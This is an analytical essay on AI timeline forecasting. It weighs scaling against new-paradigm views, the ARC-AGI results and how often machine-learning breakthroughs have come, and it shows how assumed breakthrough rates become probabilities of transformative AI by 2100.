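The best-known survey of AI researchers did not include a question about whether scaling is enough. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers," and the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the second question requiring economic deployment, but the questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Because the change from tasks to occupations moved the median by 69 years, these dates are very weak evidence of whether researchers expect to need another breakthrough.

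In a panel report published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence that the strong form of the scaling view was a minority opinion among researchers at the time. But it is unclear whether "current AI approaches" include the incremental improvements that most supporters of scaling also expect, or how different a new method would have to be. Someone who answered "very unlikely" might also have expected the missing idea within two years.

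### Transformative AI without AGI

All these questions concern AGI, but transformative AI may require less. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that progress under current methods could continue past the end of the decade or could equally run into natural limits by then. Even if it does run into limits, they expect the compute cost of running today's systems to keep falling at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual decline, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with mechanical industrialization, and think some degree of it is highly plausible even without further breakthroughs at the frontier.

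If they are right, the new-paradigm view could be true of AGI but false of transformative AI. However, making today's systems cheaper would not enable them to do tasks that none of them can do now, and the report acknowledges that such tasks could become bottlenecks for the whole economy. Whether cheap copies of today's AI would have as large an effect as the industrial revolution therefore depends on how many tasks they can't do and how much other work depends on those tasks.

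### Another route, or the only one

Let S be the year in which present methods would reach transformative AI, and N the year in which a new method would. N is the year of discovery, B, plus the time k that developers need to bring the new method up to full scale:

N = B + k

If either method is enough, transformative AI arrives in the earlier of the two years, so D = min(S, N). A possible breakthrough can then bring the date forward but never delay it. If present methods can't produce transformative AI, S is infinite and D = N. A forecaster who had relied on S must then allow time for the discovery and for the scaling that follows it. If two discoveries are necessary and the second builds on the first, the forecaster must add the two waits together.

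Most forecasters are unsure which case applies. Write q for the probability that present methods can reach transformative AI at all. Suppose that, if they can, they have a 50 per cent chance of doing so by 2040, and that a new method independently has a 40 per cent chance by the same year. The overall probability is then

P = 1 − (1 − 0.5q) × (1 − 0.4)

| Probability that present methods can get there (q) | Chance of transformative AI by 2040 |
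|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 0% | 40% |

Someone who ignored breakthroughs and assumed that present methods work would say 50 per cent. With these numbers, accounting for breakthroughs raises the forecast probability for anyone who gives present methods more than a one-in-three chance of being enough, and lowers it for everyone else. A person can therefore have real doubts about language models and still forecast an earlier date because new ideas are possible.

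The two chances are not really independent. If scaling stalls, companies will move money and researchers to new methods, which brings B forward in the cases where it matters most. Improved versions of today's systems may also help find the methods that replace them. But Sarma and colleagues describe a version of the new-paradigm view in which today's architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architecture that would, so people have to make the conceptual leap. B would then depend mainly on human researchers, and faster growth in compute would do little to speed up their work.

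### Yudkowsky against Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used both kinds of argument in his 2021 critique of Bio Anchors. He first argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine would need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. He thought the same was true of computing operations, since an unknown algorithm might need far fewer than the brain uses, and a known one might fail however many it used.

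Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm change that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to aviation, where people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. A trend line for the efficiency of earlier machines would not have predicted the date of the first aeroplane. Yudkowsky also argued from incentives that if present methods would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, many talented people would spend the intervening decades looking for something better and would probably find it. So transformative AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra thought or because something else replaced it.

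Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, answered the first two points in a way that also allows for the third. He treated the Bio Anchors date as a soft upper bound. If a developer could build transformative AI with known methods and the compute of the 2050s, a better idea could only make it arrive sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky had shown that the true date was probably earlier than the model's median, but had not given a reason to discard the model.

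But a bound of this kind holds only if the known method works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a GPT-style model of the size Cotra had in mind, trained with the techniques of the time, would level off not very far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. His position was consistent, although it can seem contradictory. In the notation above, he set q low and expected N to be early, whereas Cotra's model set q at about 90 per cent and left N out.

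Five years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted has not happened. Scaling laws have mostly held, and researchers have been able to express most improvements as a multiple of compute. Alexander sees only two clear breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. Around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the length of tasks AI can complete began to rise faster. He considers this second break interesting but too small to count as a new paradigm, and it affected a quantity Cotra's model didn't track. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for the either-or argument, because its first half came true.

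That credit should be modest, because "one way or the other, sooner than the 2050s" is compatible with either course of events, and transformative AI has not yet been built. Yudkowsky's more specific prediction, that GPT-style models would soon level off, looks much worse. But he made it about the architecture and training techniques of 2021, and the best current models also rely on a kind of training that came later. Whether he was wrong about the need for new ideas, or only about how long they would take, depends on whether one counts reasoning models as a new idea.

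### Would a new method start where language models stop?

Alexander has since argued that forecasters can mostly ignore the dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he responds to people who think AGI is far off because it needs new ideas. He says that as long as language models keep turning compute into capability, the big companies won't risk money on a replacement. If language models stall, those companies will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and one will work. Because the data centres will already exist, progress will resume at the old rate from wherever language models stopped. He concludes that extrapolating from language models gives roughly the right date even if they never reach AGI themselves.

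The part about scaling up is plausible. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to building bigger models. A successor to the transformer would have the bigger computers from the start, so k would be short. Evidence from Sutskever also supports this. He told Patel that AlexNet ran on two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, so researchers can show that a new idea works on a small machine before moving it to a large one.

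The part about discovery is much weaker. Alexander's rule of thumb gives a median wait of nine years for another advance as large as the transformer. That fits "a few months of confusion" only if somebody makes the discovery well before language models stall and it goes unused until then. Sutskever thinks few such unused ideas exist. He says that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them, whereas now there are more companies than ideas.

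On the other hand, the search for further breakthroughs has begun without waiting for progress to stall. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that *The Economist* counted 29 new research laboratories founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. The investment is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show that the laboratories' ideas are good.

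Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's learning methods might inform AGI, rejects Alexander's picture for a different reason. He also doubts that language models will reach superintelligence, but he doesn't expect their successor to continue their progress smoothly. He thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning algorithm, that someone will eventually work it out, and that a machine using it will need little data and compute. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, it will be at most about 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence, which would leave forecasters almost no trend to extrapolate.

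Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from about 10^24 operations. If training compute has grown 3.6 times a year since 2020, the largest training runs now use about 2 × 10^26. Developers would then already have about 200 times the compute they need, if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. T′ would be in the past, as McCarthy believed in the 1970s that it was, and developers would lack only the discovery.

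Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also doesn't insist that scaling language models will be enough, but he expects a slower transition. He argues that somebody will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the finished one. That version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime, would run on an enormous cluster and could be combined with language models. People would have advance warning. He estimates from the record of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best human takes about 30 to 300 times more compute.

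Those figures are compatible with a fast transition. A thousand human lifetimes of computation is 10^27 operations. On the estimate above, that is only about five times the largest current training runs, and ordinary growth would supply it in little more than a year. Increasing training compute by a factor of 30 to 300 would take roughly three to four and a half years, but much less if the data centres already exist. In Greenblatt's account, the main delay would come from turning an inefficient algorithm into an efficient one. Byrnes expects little such work, because he thinks the brain's algorithm is simple and neuroscientists have already published a vast amount about its details.

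History mostly supports Greenblatt. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a sudden large improvement for years when the technology could make a lot of money, though he can name exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Another argument for Greenblatt's view is that evolution proceeds by small steps, so the brain's algorithm presumably grew out of parts that were each useful on their own. The reply is that engineers copying a finished machine need not retrace those steps. A copy of a steam engine, for example, may do nothing until the last part is in place.

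SSI provides a small piece of recent evidence that new methods still need a lot of compute. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in July to invest in the company and supply new machines that should increase its training capacity tenfold. Sutskever said he had research that deserved to be scaled up. If his method is as new as he implies, it still seems to need a very large computer, as Alexander and Greenblatt would expect. The method itself is unknown. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* repeats speculation that SSI's first model updates its own weights as it reads, which would be a form of continual learning. But the main testimony came from a researcher who said he had tried a remarkable model but didn't name the company that made it.

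Alexander's claim is therefore much more convincing about what happens after a discovery than about when the discovery comes. A forecaster who accepts it should still assign some probability to a plateau of unknown length, and a little to a jump of the kind Byrnes describes.

### What the ARC-AGI results show

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to directly measuring what the sceptics say is missing. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first one in 2019 to test learning from few examples. Each puzzle shows a handful of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It places the solver in small interactive worlds, all of which people can solve, and gives no instructions, so the solver has to discover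 the goal as well as the rules.

AI systems improved quickly on both tests. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 per cent in May 2025 to above 90 per cent in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, according to the foundation, the best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63 per cent in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day when it ran with different surrounding software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the 63 per cent score as the fair comparison with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

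The claim in 2025 that language models could not solve unfamiliar puzzles of this sort proved wrong about later systems, but it is less clear whether those systems use the same method. Ordinary language models scored very low on the original ARC test for years, even as developers made them much larger. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored above 75 per cent, because it was trained in a new way and used more compute when answering.

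Reasoning models therefore count as a breakthrough, but it is harder to call them a new paradigm because they are still transformers. The sceptics of 2023 can fairly say that something was missing, and supporters of scaling can reply that developers supplied it within about two years without replacing the architecture. The later gains, from 3 per cent to 90 per cent, are better evidence for the scaling view, since no publicly known change of similar size occurred during that rise. This evidence is incomplete, because companies now keep many of their methods secret.

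The tests may also overstate how general the progress is. Sutskever suspects that developers, often without meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. Keeping the puzzles hidden stops a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but later only 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar problem evidently did not carry over to the next, which is Sutskever's complaint. Six months later, much of that gap had also closed.

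Sarma and colleagues propose to settle the question by checking whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more improve performance on tasks that are truly new to the model. The ARC results suggest a stricter version of this test. So far, scores on each new edition have started near zero and risen quickly once developers could see what the tasks required. If present methods are acquiring the ability that Sutskever finds missing, models should score high on a future edition from the start, including models whose training finished before anyone outside the foundation had seen the format.

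## How often have breakthroughs come in machine learning, and how large were they?

A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs another breakthrough has to estimate when it will come, and the obvious evidence is how often earlier ones came. Several people have listed past breakthroughs, but they counted such different things that there is some support in their lists for almost any rate.

### Counting from lists

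In 2018 the Median Group, a research group that also built a forecasting model based on insights, compiled a timeline of the insights that current AI required. It defines an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a machine do more without using more resources. The timeline goes back about two thousand years, to Han dynasty China, so it must include a good deal of mathematics developed without any thought of intelligent machines. Including that mathematics is defensible, since nobody could train a neural network without algebra and calculus, but the number of insights then depends on how finely one divides the history of mathematics.

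Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten has only six landmarks. They are neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron, a network with intermediate layers between input and output (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human ratings of their answers (2022) and reasoning models (2024). Taking 1950 as the start, even this short list gives very different rates:

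| Landmarks counted | Period | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1950–2026 | 6 | 12.7 years |
| Without the two that kept the transformer design | 1950–2026 | 4 | 19 years |
| All since 2010 | 2010–2026 | 4 | 4 years |
| All since 2017 | 2017–2026 | 3 | 3 years |

The two shortest intervals are too short because the periods used to calculate them both begin in the year of a landmark. If the period starts in 2011 instead of 2010, there are three landmarks in fifteen years, or one every five years. The 19-year figure suits the new-paradigm view, since chatbots and reasoning models are both still transformers. A forecaster who thinks another advance like reasoning models would be enough can use a shorter interval.

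Other lists have vague rules for inclusion. The European Commission's *AI History Timeline* covers breakthroughs since 1950, but its compilers say only that online sources inspired the selection. Nobody else could reproduce such a count or tell whether a new discovery belongs in it.

A looser definition of a breakthrough produces a much longer list. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists technical changes to how language models are trained, including using other models to rephrase training text. It estimates that Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, gives about a twofold gain by itself. No list of landmarks would include Muon, but a few improvements of that size multiply to as large a gain as a famous breakthrough.

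The pace of progress also limits how often large breakthroughs can come. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the measured rate that the Bio Anchors comparison used. If tenfold improvements supplied all of that growth, there would be one about every two years. Hundredfold improvements could come only every four years or so, and any contribution from small changes would make the large ones rarer. A forecaster therefore can't assume both a tenfold breakthrough every year and a threefold annual trend, at least if both numbers measure the same thing.

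### Hindsight and recent work

The Median Group and Alexander both started from current AI and worked backwards, so every entry is a step on the path that led to today's systems. Their lists leave out ideas that looked just as promising and went nowhere. They also leave out some successes on other paths. Alexander's list, for example, has neither the LSTM nor AlphaGo. Counting the entries therefore gives the number of steps on one successful path, not how often research produces a step of that size. If LeCun or Marcus is right about what language models lack, the next step may also come from work outside the path covered by either list.

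Recent breakthroughs are also hard to count, because people recognise a breakthrough by what it led to, and last year's methods have not had time to lead to much. A long historical list will therefore tend to include fewer recent breakthroughs even if the pace of discovery has not slowed. But short lists can give recent work too much weight, because recent events are vivid. Alexander lists three landmarks since 2017 and none between 1967 and 2010, although the LSTM dates from that period.

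One remedy is to leave the most recent years out of both the count and the period. If it takes five years to recognise a breakthrough, Alexander's list shrinks to four landmarks in 71 years, or one every 18 years. Had he drawn up the list in 2016, it would have had three landmarks in 66 years, or one every 22 years. His full list, drawn up ten years later, gives one every 12.7 years, and it is hard to say how much of the change comes from faster discovery.

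### What reasoning models were worth

Researchers compare the sizes of breakthroughs using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise under the old method to match what the new method achieves. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated this gain for reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025.

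They started with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For OpenAI's GPT series, they fitted an S-shaped curve that relates pretraining compute to benchmark scores. Then they took the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and used the curve to find how much pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match it. The gain is

G = C* / C₀

where C* is that hypothetical compute and C₀ is the compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model that o1 probably grew out of. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, G was about 9. Across two sets of mathematics problems and other pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a centre of about 10. The extra training itself probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute. Ho and Berg think the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these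 benchmarks. In the Bio Anchors example, a tenfold gain was worth just under a year.

Ho and Berg admit that the estimate is rough. They had few models to work with and had to guess which ordinary model lay behind each reasoning model. Their curve also ignores other improvements in pretraining, which could make the gain look smaller than it was. A more basic problem is that reasoning models generate more text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already generated two to three times as much as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly equal parts of the gain to the new training and to the longer output, so if the total gain was tenfold, each contributed about threefold.

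*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes much more of the gain to longer answers. On this view, reasoning training mainly helps a model make good use of extra compute while it answers, and that compute is needed again for every answer. People who see the training as valuable in itself point out that, even with their thinking turned off, reasoning models do better on mathematics and science than models without it. The even split that Ho and Berg found is consistent with both positions. It also means that a single compute-equivalent gain describes reasoning models badly, because they reduced the training compute needed to reach a given score but increased the compute needed to use the model.

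The gain also varied across tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. A discovery may therefore be worth a factor of ten on one benchmark and nothing on another, and neither number measures its value for transformative AI.

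### The break in 2024

If reasoning models were a breakthrough, their effect should appear in broader measures of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best score to date from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fit best with the break at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI calls an acceleration of about 90 per cent.

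The evidence for a break is decent but not overwhelming. It comes from only 17 record-setting models, and the 90 per cent interval for the speed-up runs from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. When the researchers resampled the data, two lines did better than one 80 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the test. They did not compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

Reasoning models could still explain the break, even though its interval ends on 19 August 2024 and OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September. The method could easily date the break too early, because it required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model and found gains of 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the other on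 the day the first ones came out. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards, so forcing them to meet can make a jump in September look like a bend in the spring.

These lines also give a second estimate of size, because at the old pace of just over 6 points a year, a jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress. That is close to the figure that follows from Ho and Berg's tenfold gain. The change in slope mattered more than the jump. If ordinary models had continued along their line, the difference in slopes would have added more than 13 points by June 2026, nearly three times the initial jump.

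Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models' results on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, although several smoothly accelerating curves did well on individual measures. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models appeared. The report also warns that several changes came within a few months of each other: developers used much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more compute to produce answers. These changes could be counted as one method or three.

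The scores themselves give a further reason for doubt. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the best ordinary model of February 2024, scored 126.5. Over the next twelve months the best ordinary score rose 11 points, to 137.6. Ordinary models went from almost no improvement to improving nearly as fast as reasoning models, and several of their gains came before anyone outside the companies could use a reasoning model. The average of 6 points a year hides this acceleration. GPT-4's unusually large lead, which rivals spent a year closing, and the uncertainty of several points either way in its score may explain part of the acceleration, but something besides reasoning was still speeding up in 2024.

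The way Epoch AI classifies models also favours the breakthrough explanation. It counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line for reasoning models includes every improvement since then, whatever its source.

Some of the steeper slope may be temporary. The compute that OpenAI used for reasoning training grew about tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out that growth at that pace would soon bring this stage up to the size of the largest training runs, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year, the same rate as training compute overall. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects slower progress to return in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason. The index showed no slowdown by June 2026, when the top score was still close to the line of 14 points a year. If progress does slow, the breakthrough will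 have produced a jump and a burst of catching up, but if it never does, reasoning models will look more like a lasting change in the rate of progress, which matters far more to a forecast than any fixed multiple of compute.

All of this assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not equal the step from 85 to 100, and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a different statistical model. A jump relative to models from the same month would probably still appear if the scale changed. A change of slope over several years is less certain, because stretching the upper part of the scale could create one.

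### How unusual are large jumps?

One discovery, chosen because it was famous, can't show how common such discoveries are. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla looked instead at ordinary records, collecting 1,552 improvements on the best known result across 435 machine learning benchmarks. They also studied speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has long series of records, which machine learning lacks.

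They measured each improvement in the log-odds of an error, so that a fall in the error rate from 50 to 27 per cent counts the same as a fall from 2 to about 0.75 per cent. Gains shrank as records accumulated. In their fitted model, the typical size of the nth improvement on a benchmark is

size of nth gain ≈ size of first gain × n^(−0.57)

By this formula, the tenth improvement is about a quarter as large as the first. Improvements shrank less than in speedrunning, which the paper takes as weak evidence that the benchmarks were still far from their limits. Individual gains varied widely around the trend. Improvements ten times larger than the recent norm should occur about once in fifty records, so the paper concludes that sudden large improvements are unlikely but can't be ruled out.

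Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records stayed constant or grew slowly. Moravec once compared research to holding lottery tickets. If researchers drew tickets at a constant rate, each new record would take about 2.7 times as long to arrive as the one before, because each record is harder to beat by luck. The observed gaps didn't grow that fast, so either researchers were rapidly increasing their rate of attempts or, unlike lottery players, they were learning from earlier results.

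The data end in November 2021, before ChatGPT and reasoning models. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements and the average was between three and four, so the rate of one in fifty comes from pooling many short series. The data also leave out any breakthrough that opened up a task with no benchmark yet.

A large jump on one benchmark is also not the same as a breakthrough. At a rate of one in fifty, a collection of this size would contain about 30 large jumps, and most might have happened because somebody finally took a neglected problem seriously. A method like the transformer improves results on many benchmarks at once. The model treats deviations from the trend as independent of each other, so it can't be used to estimate how often such methods appear. The speedrunning data provide slight evidence about changes of pace, as opposed to single jumps. Only a few of the 25 series suddenly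 switched to faster progress, and none seemed to do so twice.

For technology in general, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for discontinuities and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. The brightness of artificial light had one known discontinuity, when argon flashes, which use an explosion to make gas glow, delivered about a thousand years of progress at once. Book production between 600 and 1800 had five discontinuities of more than ten years, four of them more than a century, but the data points were 50 or 100 years apart, so a period of fast growth could look like a sudden jump. The group index of light, which describes how much a material slows a pulse of light, jumped by 22 years' worth of progress in 1995. Telecommunications performance probably had no discontinuities.

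These examples show that enormous jumps happen, but four metrics aren't enough to estimate how often. That would require choosing metrics in a way that doesn't favour famous inventions. Measured the same way, the jump that came with reasoning models was worth nine months of progress, too little to count as a ten-year discontinuity. This is partly because AI was already moving fast. The same invention in a field that had hardly moved for decades would have been worth many years of progress, so counts of discontinuities in slow-moving technologies may be a poor guide to AI.

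### From invention to effect

A forecaster who knew the date of the next breakthrough would still need to know how soon it would matter. The usual example is the five years from the transformer in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022, but models also grew much larger in that time. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly ten thousand times the 2 × 10^21 used for the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. METR's time horizon rose from about two seconds to five minutes over the same period.

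Alexander expects a new method to avoid most of this delay because the data centres already exist. But ChatGPT also depended on training on human ratings, which he lists as a separate landmark, dated 2022. Part of the five years was therefore a wait for a second idea, which more computers would not obviously have shortened.

Reasoning models are a better test because they arrived when the data centres were already there. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek and Google each had a reasoning model out by late January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February, so the method spread to the main competitors in less than six months. This supports Alexander, but it measures the delay from a product release. Researchers had shown by 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and the delay from then was more than two years.

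Reasoning training started from language models that companies had already trained, so the first versions needed little extra compute. A new paradigm might lack this advantage, because a replacement for the language model would have to be trained from scratch. That need not take long on existing machines. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in an estimated 55 days, according to Epoch AI's data. The larger risk is that the new method runs poorly on those machines. If it is as hard to split across thousands of chips as the LSTM was, existing data centres will shorten the delay much less than Alexander expects, and k could again be several years while engineers find a version that the chips can run efficiently.

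## How does an assumed breakthrough rate become a probability by 2100?

A count of past breakthroughs gives a forecaster a rate, but the forecast date also depends on how many more breakthroughs transformative AI needs. At an average of one breakthrough every twenty years, someone who thinks one is missing should expect to wait about twenty years, while someone who thinks four are missing should expect to wait about eighty. Each forecasting model in this part of the literature has to treat the rate, the number needed or the timing as uncertain, and which one it chooses often affects the result more than the historical evidence does.

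### A constant rate

Suppose that breakthroughs come at an average rate of r a year, and that the chance of one is the same every month, however long ago the last one came. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. There are 74 years between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100, so the expected number of breakthroughs in that time is m = 74r. If transformative AI needs n more, the chance that all of them arrive by 2100 is

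P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

The bracket adds up the probabilities of getting too few breakthroughs, from none up to n − 1. At one breakthrough every 20 years, m is 3.7, and the probability of getting none is e^(−3.7), or about 2.5 per cent.

| Average interval | One needed | Two needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | over 99%, median wait 3.5 years | over 99%, 8 years | over 99%, 18 years |
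| 20 years | 98%, 14 years | 88%, 34 years | 51%, 73 years |
| 50 years | 77%, 35 years | 44%, 84 years | 6%, 184 years |

Forecasters can therefore agree that transformative AI will almost certainly arrive by 2100 even if their median dates differ by a decade or more. If one breakthrough is missing, intervals of 5 and 20 years both give a probability of at least 98 per cent by 2100, but the median date is 2030 with the shorter interval and 2040 with the longer. If two are missing, the medians are 2035 and 2060.

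The more breakthroughs are missing, the faster they must come. For a 90 per cent chance by 2100, the rate must be at least one every 32 years if one is missing, every 19 years if two are and every 11 years if four are. Someone who shares Hassabis's guess of one or two more can be fairly confident about 2100 even at the slower rates that the historical lists suggest, but someone who thinks four are missing can't.

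These dates are for the last discovery. Any years that developers then spend scaling it up come on top.

### When the rate is unknown

Nobody knows r. One way to forecast without it is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Suppose that A years have passed since the last breakthrough and that today is an ordinary moment in the gap before the next one, so that the elapsed time is equally likely to be any fraction of the whole gap. More than t years remain only if that fraction is below A/(A + t), and the chance of that is

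P(wait longer than t) = A / (A + t)

The median wait is then A, the lower quartile is a third of A and the upper quartile is three times A. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the rule to the nine years since the transformer and gets a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within three years and an even chance within nine, or by 2035. He doesn't give the upper quartile, but the formula puts it at 27 years, so there is a one-in-four chance that the wait lasts past 2053.

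Lindy's law gives long waits a higher probability than a constant rate does. A Poisson process with the same nine-year median has an average interval of 13 years and leaves only a 0.3 per cent chance of no breakthrough by 2100, compared with 11 per cent under Lindy's law. A long wait is evidence that breakthroughs are rarer than previously thought, which Lindy's law takes into account and a fixed rate cannot.

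If several breakthroughs are missing and the same unknown rate applies to all of them, the chance of getting n within t years is (t/(A + t))^n. With A at nine years, the chance by 2100 is 79 per cent for two breakthroughs and 63 per cent for four. The four-breakthrough figure is higher than the 51 per cent in the table, mainly because a nine-year gap suggests a faster rate than one every 20 years.

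The rule's weakness is that its answer depends on which event you count from. Alexander also applies it to deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and gets a median of 16 years and a lower quartile of about five. Counting from the first reasoning models in 2024 would give a median of two years. The rule also works poorly just after a breakthrough. In 2018 it would have predicted another breakthrough like the transformer within about a year. Tom Davidson, whose own model comes up below, compares this to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for one more month. We know that buildings usually last longer, but the rule doesn't take such knowledge into account. It works best when the wait has already lasted much longer than anyone expected.

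A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thinks the rule errs in the other direction. If the number of people who wonder about AI dates grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the wait, and the typical one lives one doubling before it. In Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI papers grows 11.4 per cent a year, so on this argument the remaining wait is one doubling time, or a little over six years. But the same argument would have given about the same wait in 2000.

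A better remedy for the choice of clock is to use more than one gap. Suppose that a forecaster begins with no idea of even the order of magnitude of r, and that c breakthroughs came in the last Y years. The chance of none in the next t years is then

P(none in t years) = (Y / (Y + t))^c

Lindy's law is the special case of the formula with one breakthrough, the transformer, in nine years. Alexander's list has four breakthroughs in 76 years, excluding the two landmarks that kept the transformer design. For that list, the formula gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one more by 2100, compared with 98 per cent if the rate were known to be one every 19 years. Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the chance of at least two more from 90 to 80 per cent, and of at least four more from 55 to 49 per cent. For a list of this length, not knowing the rate lowers the chances moderately, and the choice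 of which events to count is a larger source of uncertainty.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson applied similar reasoning directly to AGI, skipping the intermediate breakthroughs. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that they had not yet built AGI. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI by some future year.

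He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year as a trial that might produce AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next trial succeeds after f failures is 1/(f + 2). After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, that is 1 in 66, which gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent within ten. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. With trials of a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99 per cent. He therefore replaced the rule with a more general one:

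Chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (G + f/v)

Here 1/G is the first-trial probability, the chance assigned to success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how slowly the estimate changes with evidence. If someone starts at 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Laplace's rule is the case with G = 2 and v = 1.

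To choose G, Davidson looked at other ambitious projects. He listed 11 technologies and scientific goals that serious research fields had set out to achieve and did, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowered the annual probability it implied. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value, but he considers all of these arguments weak.

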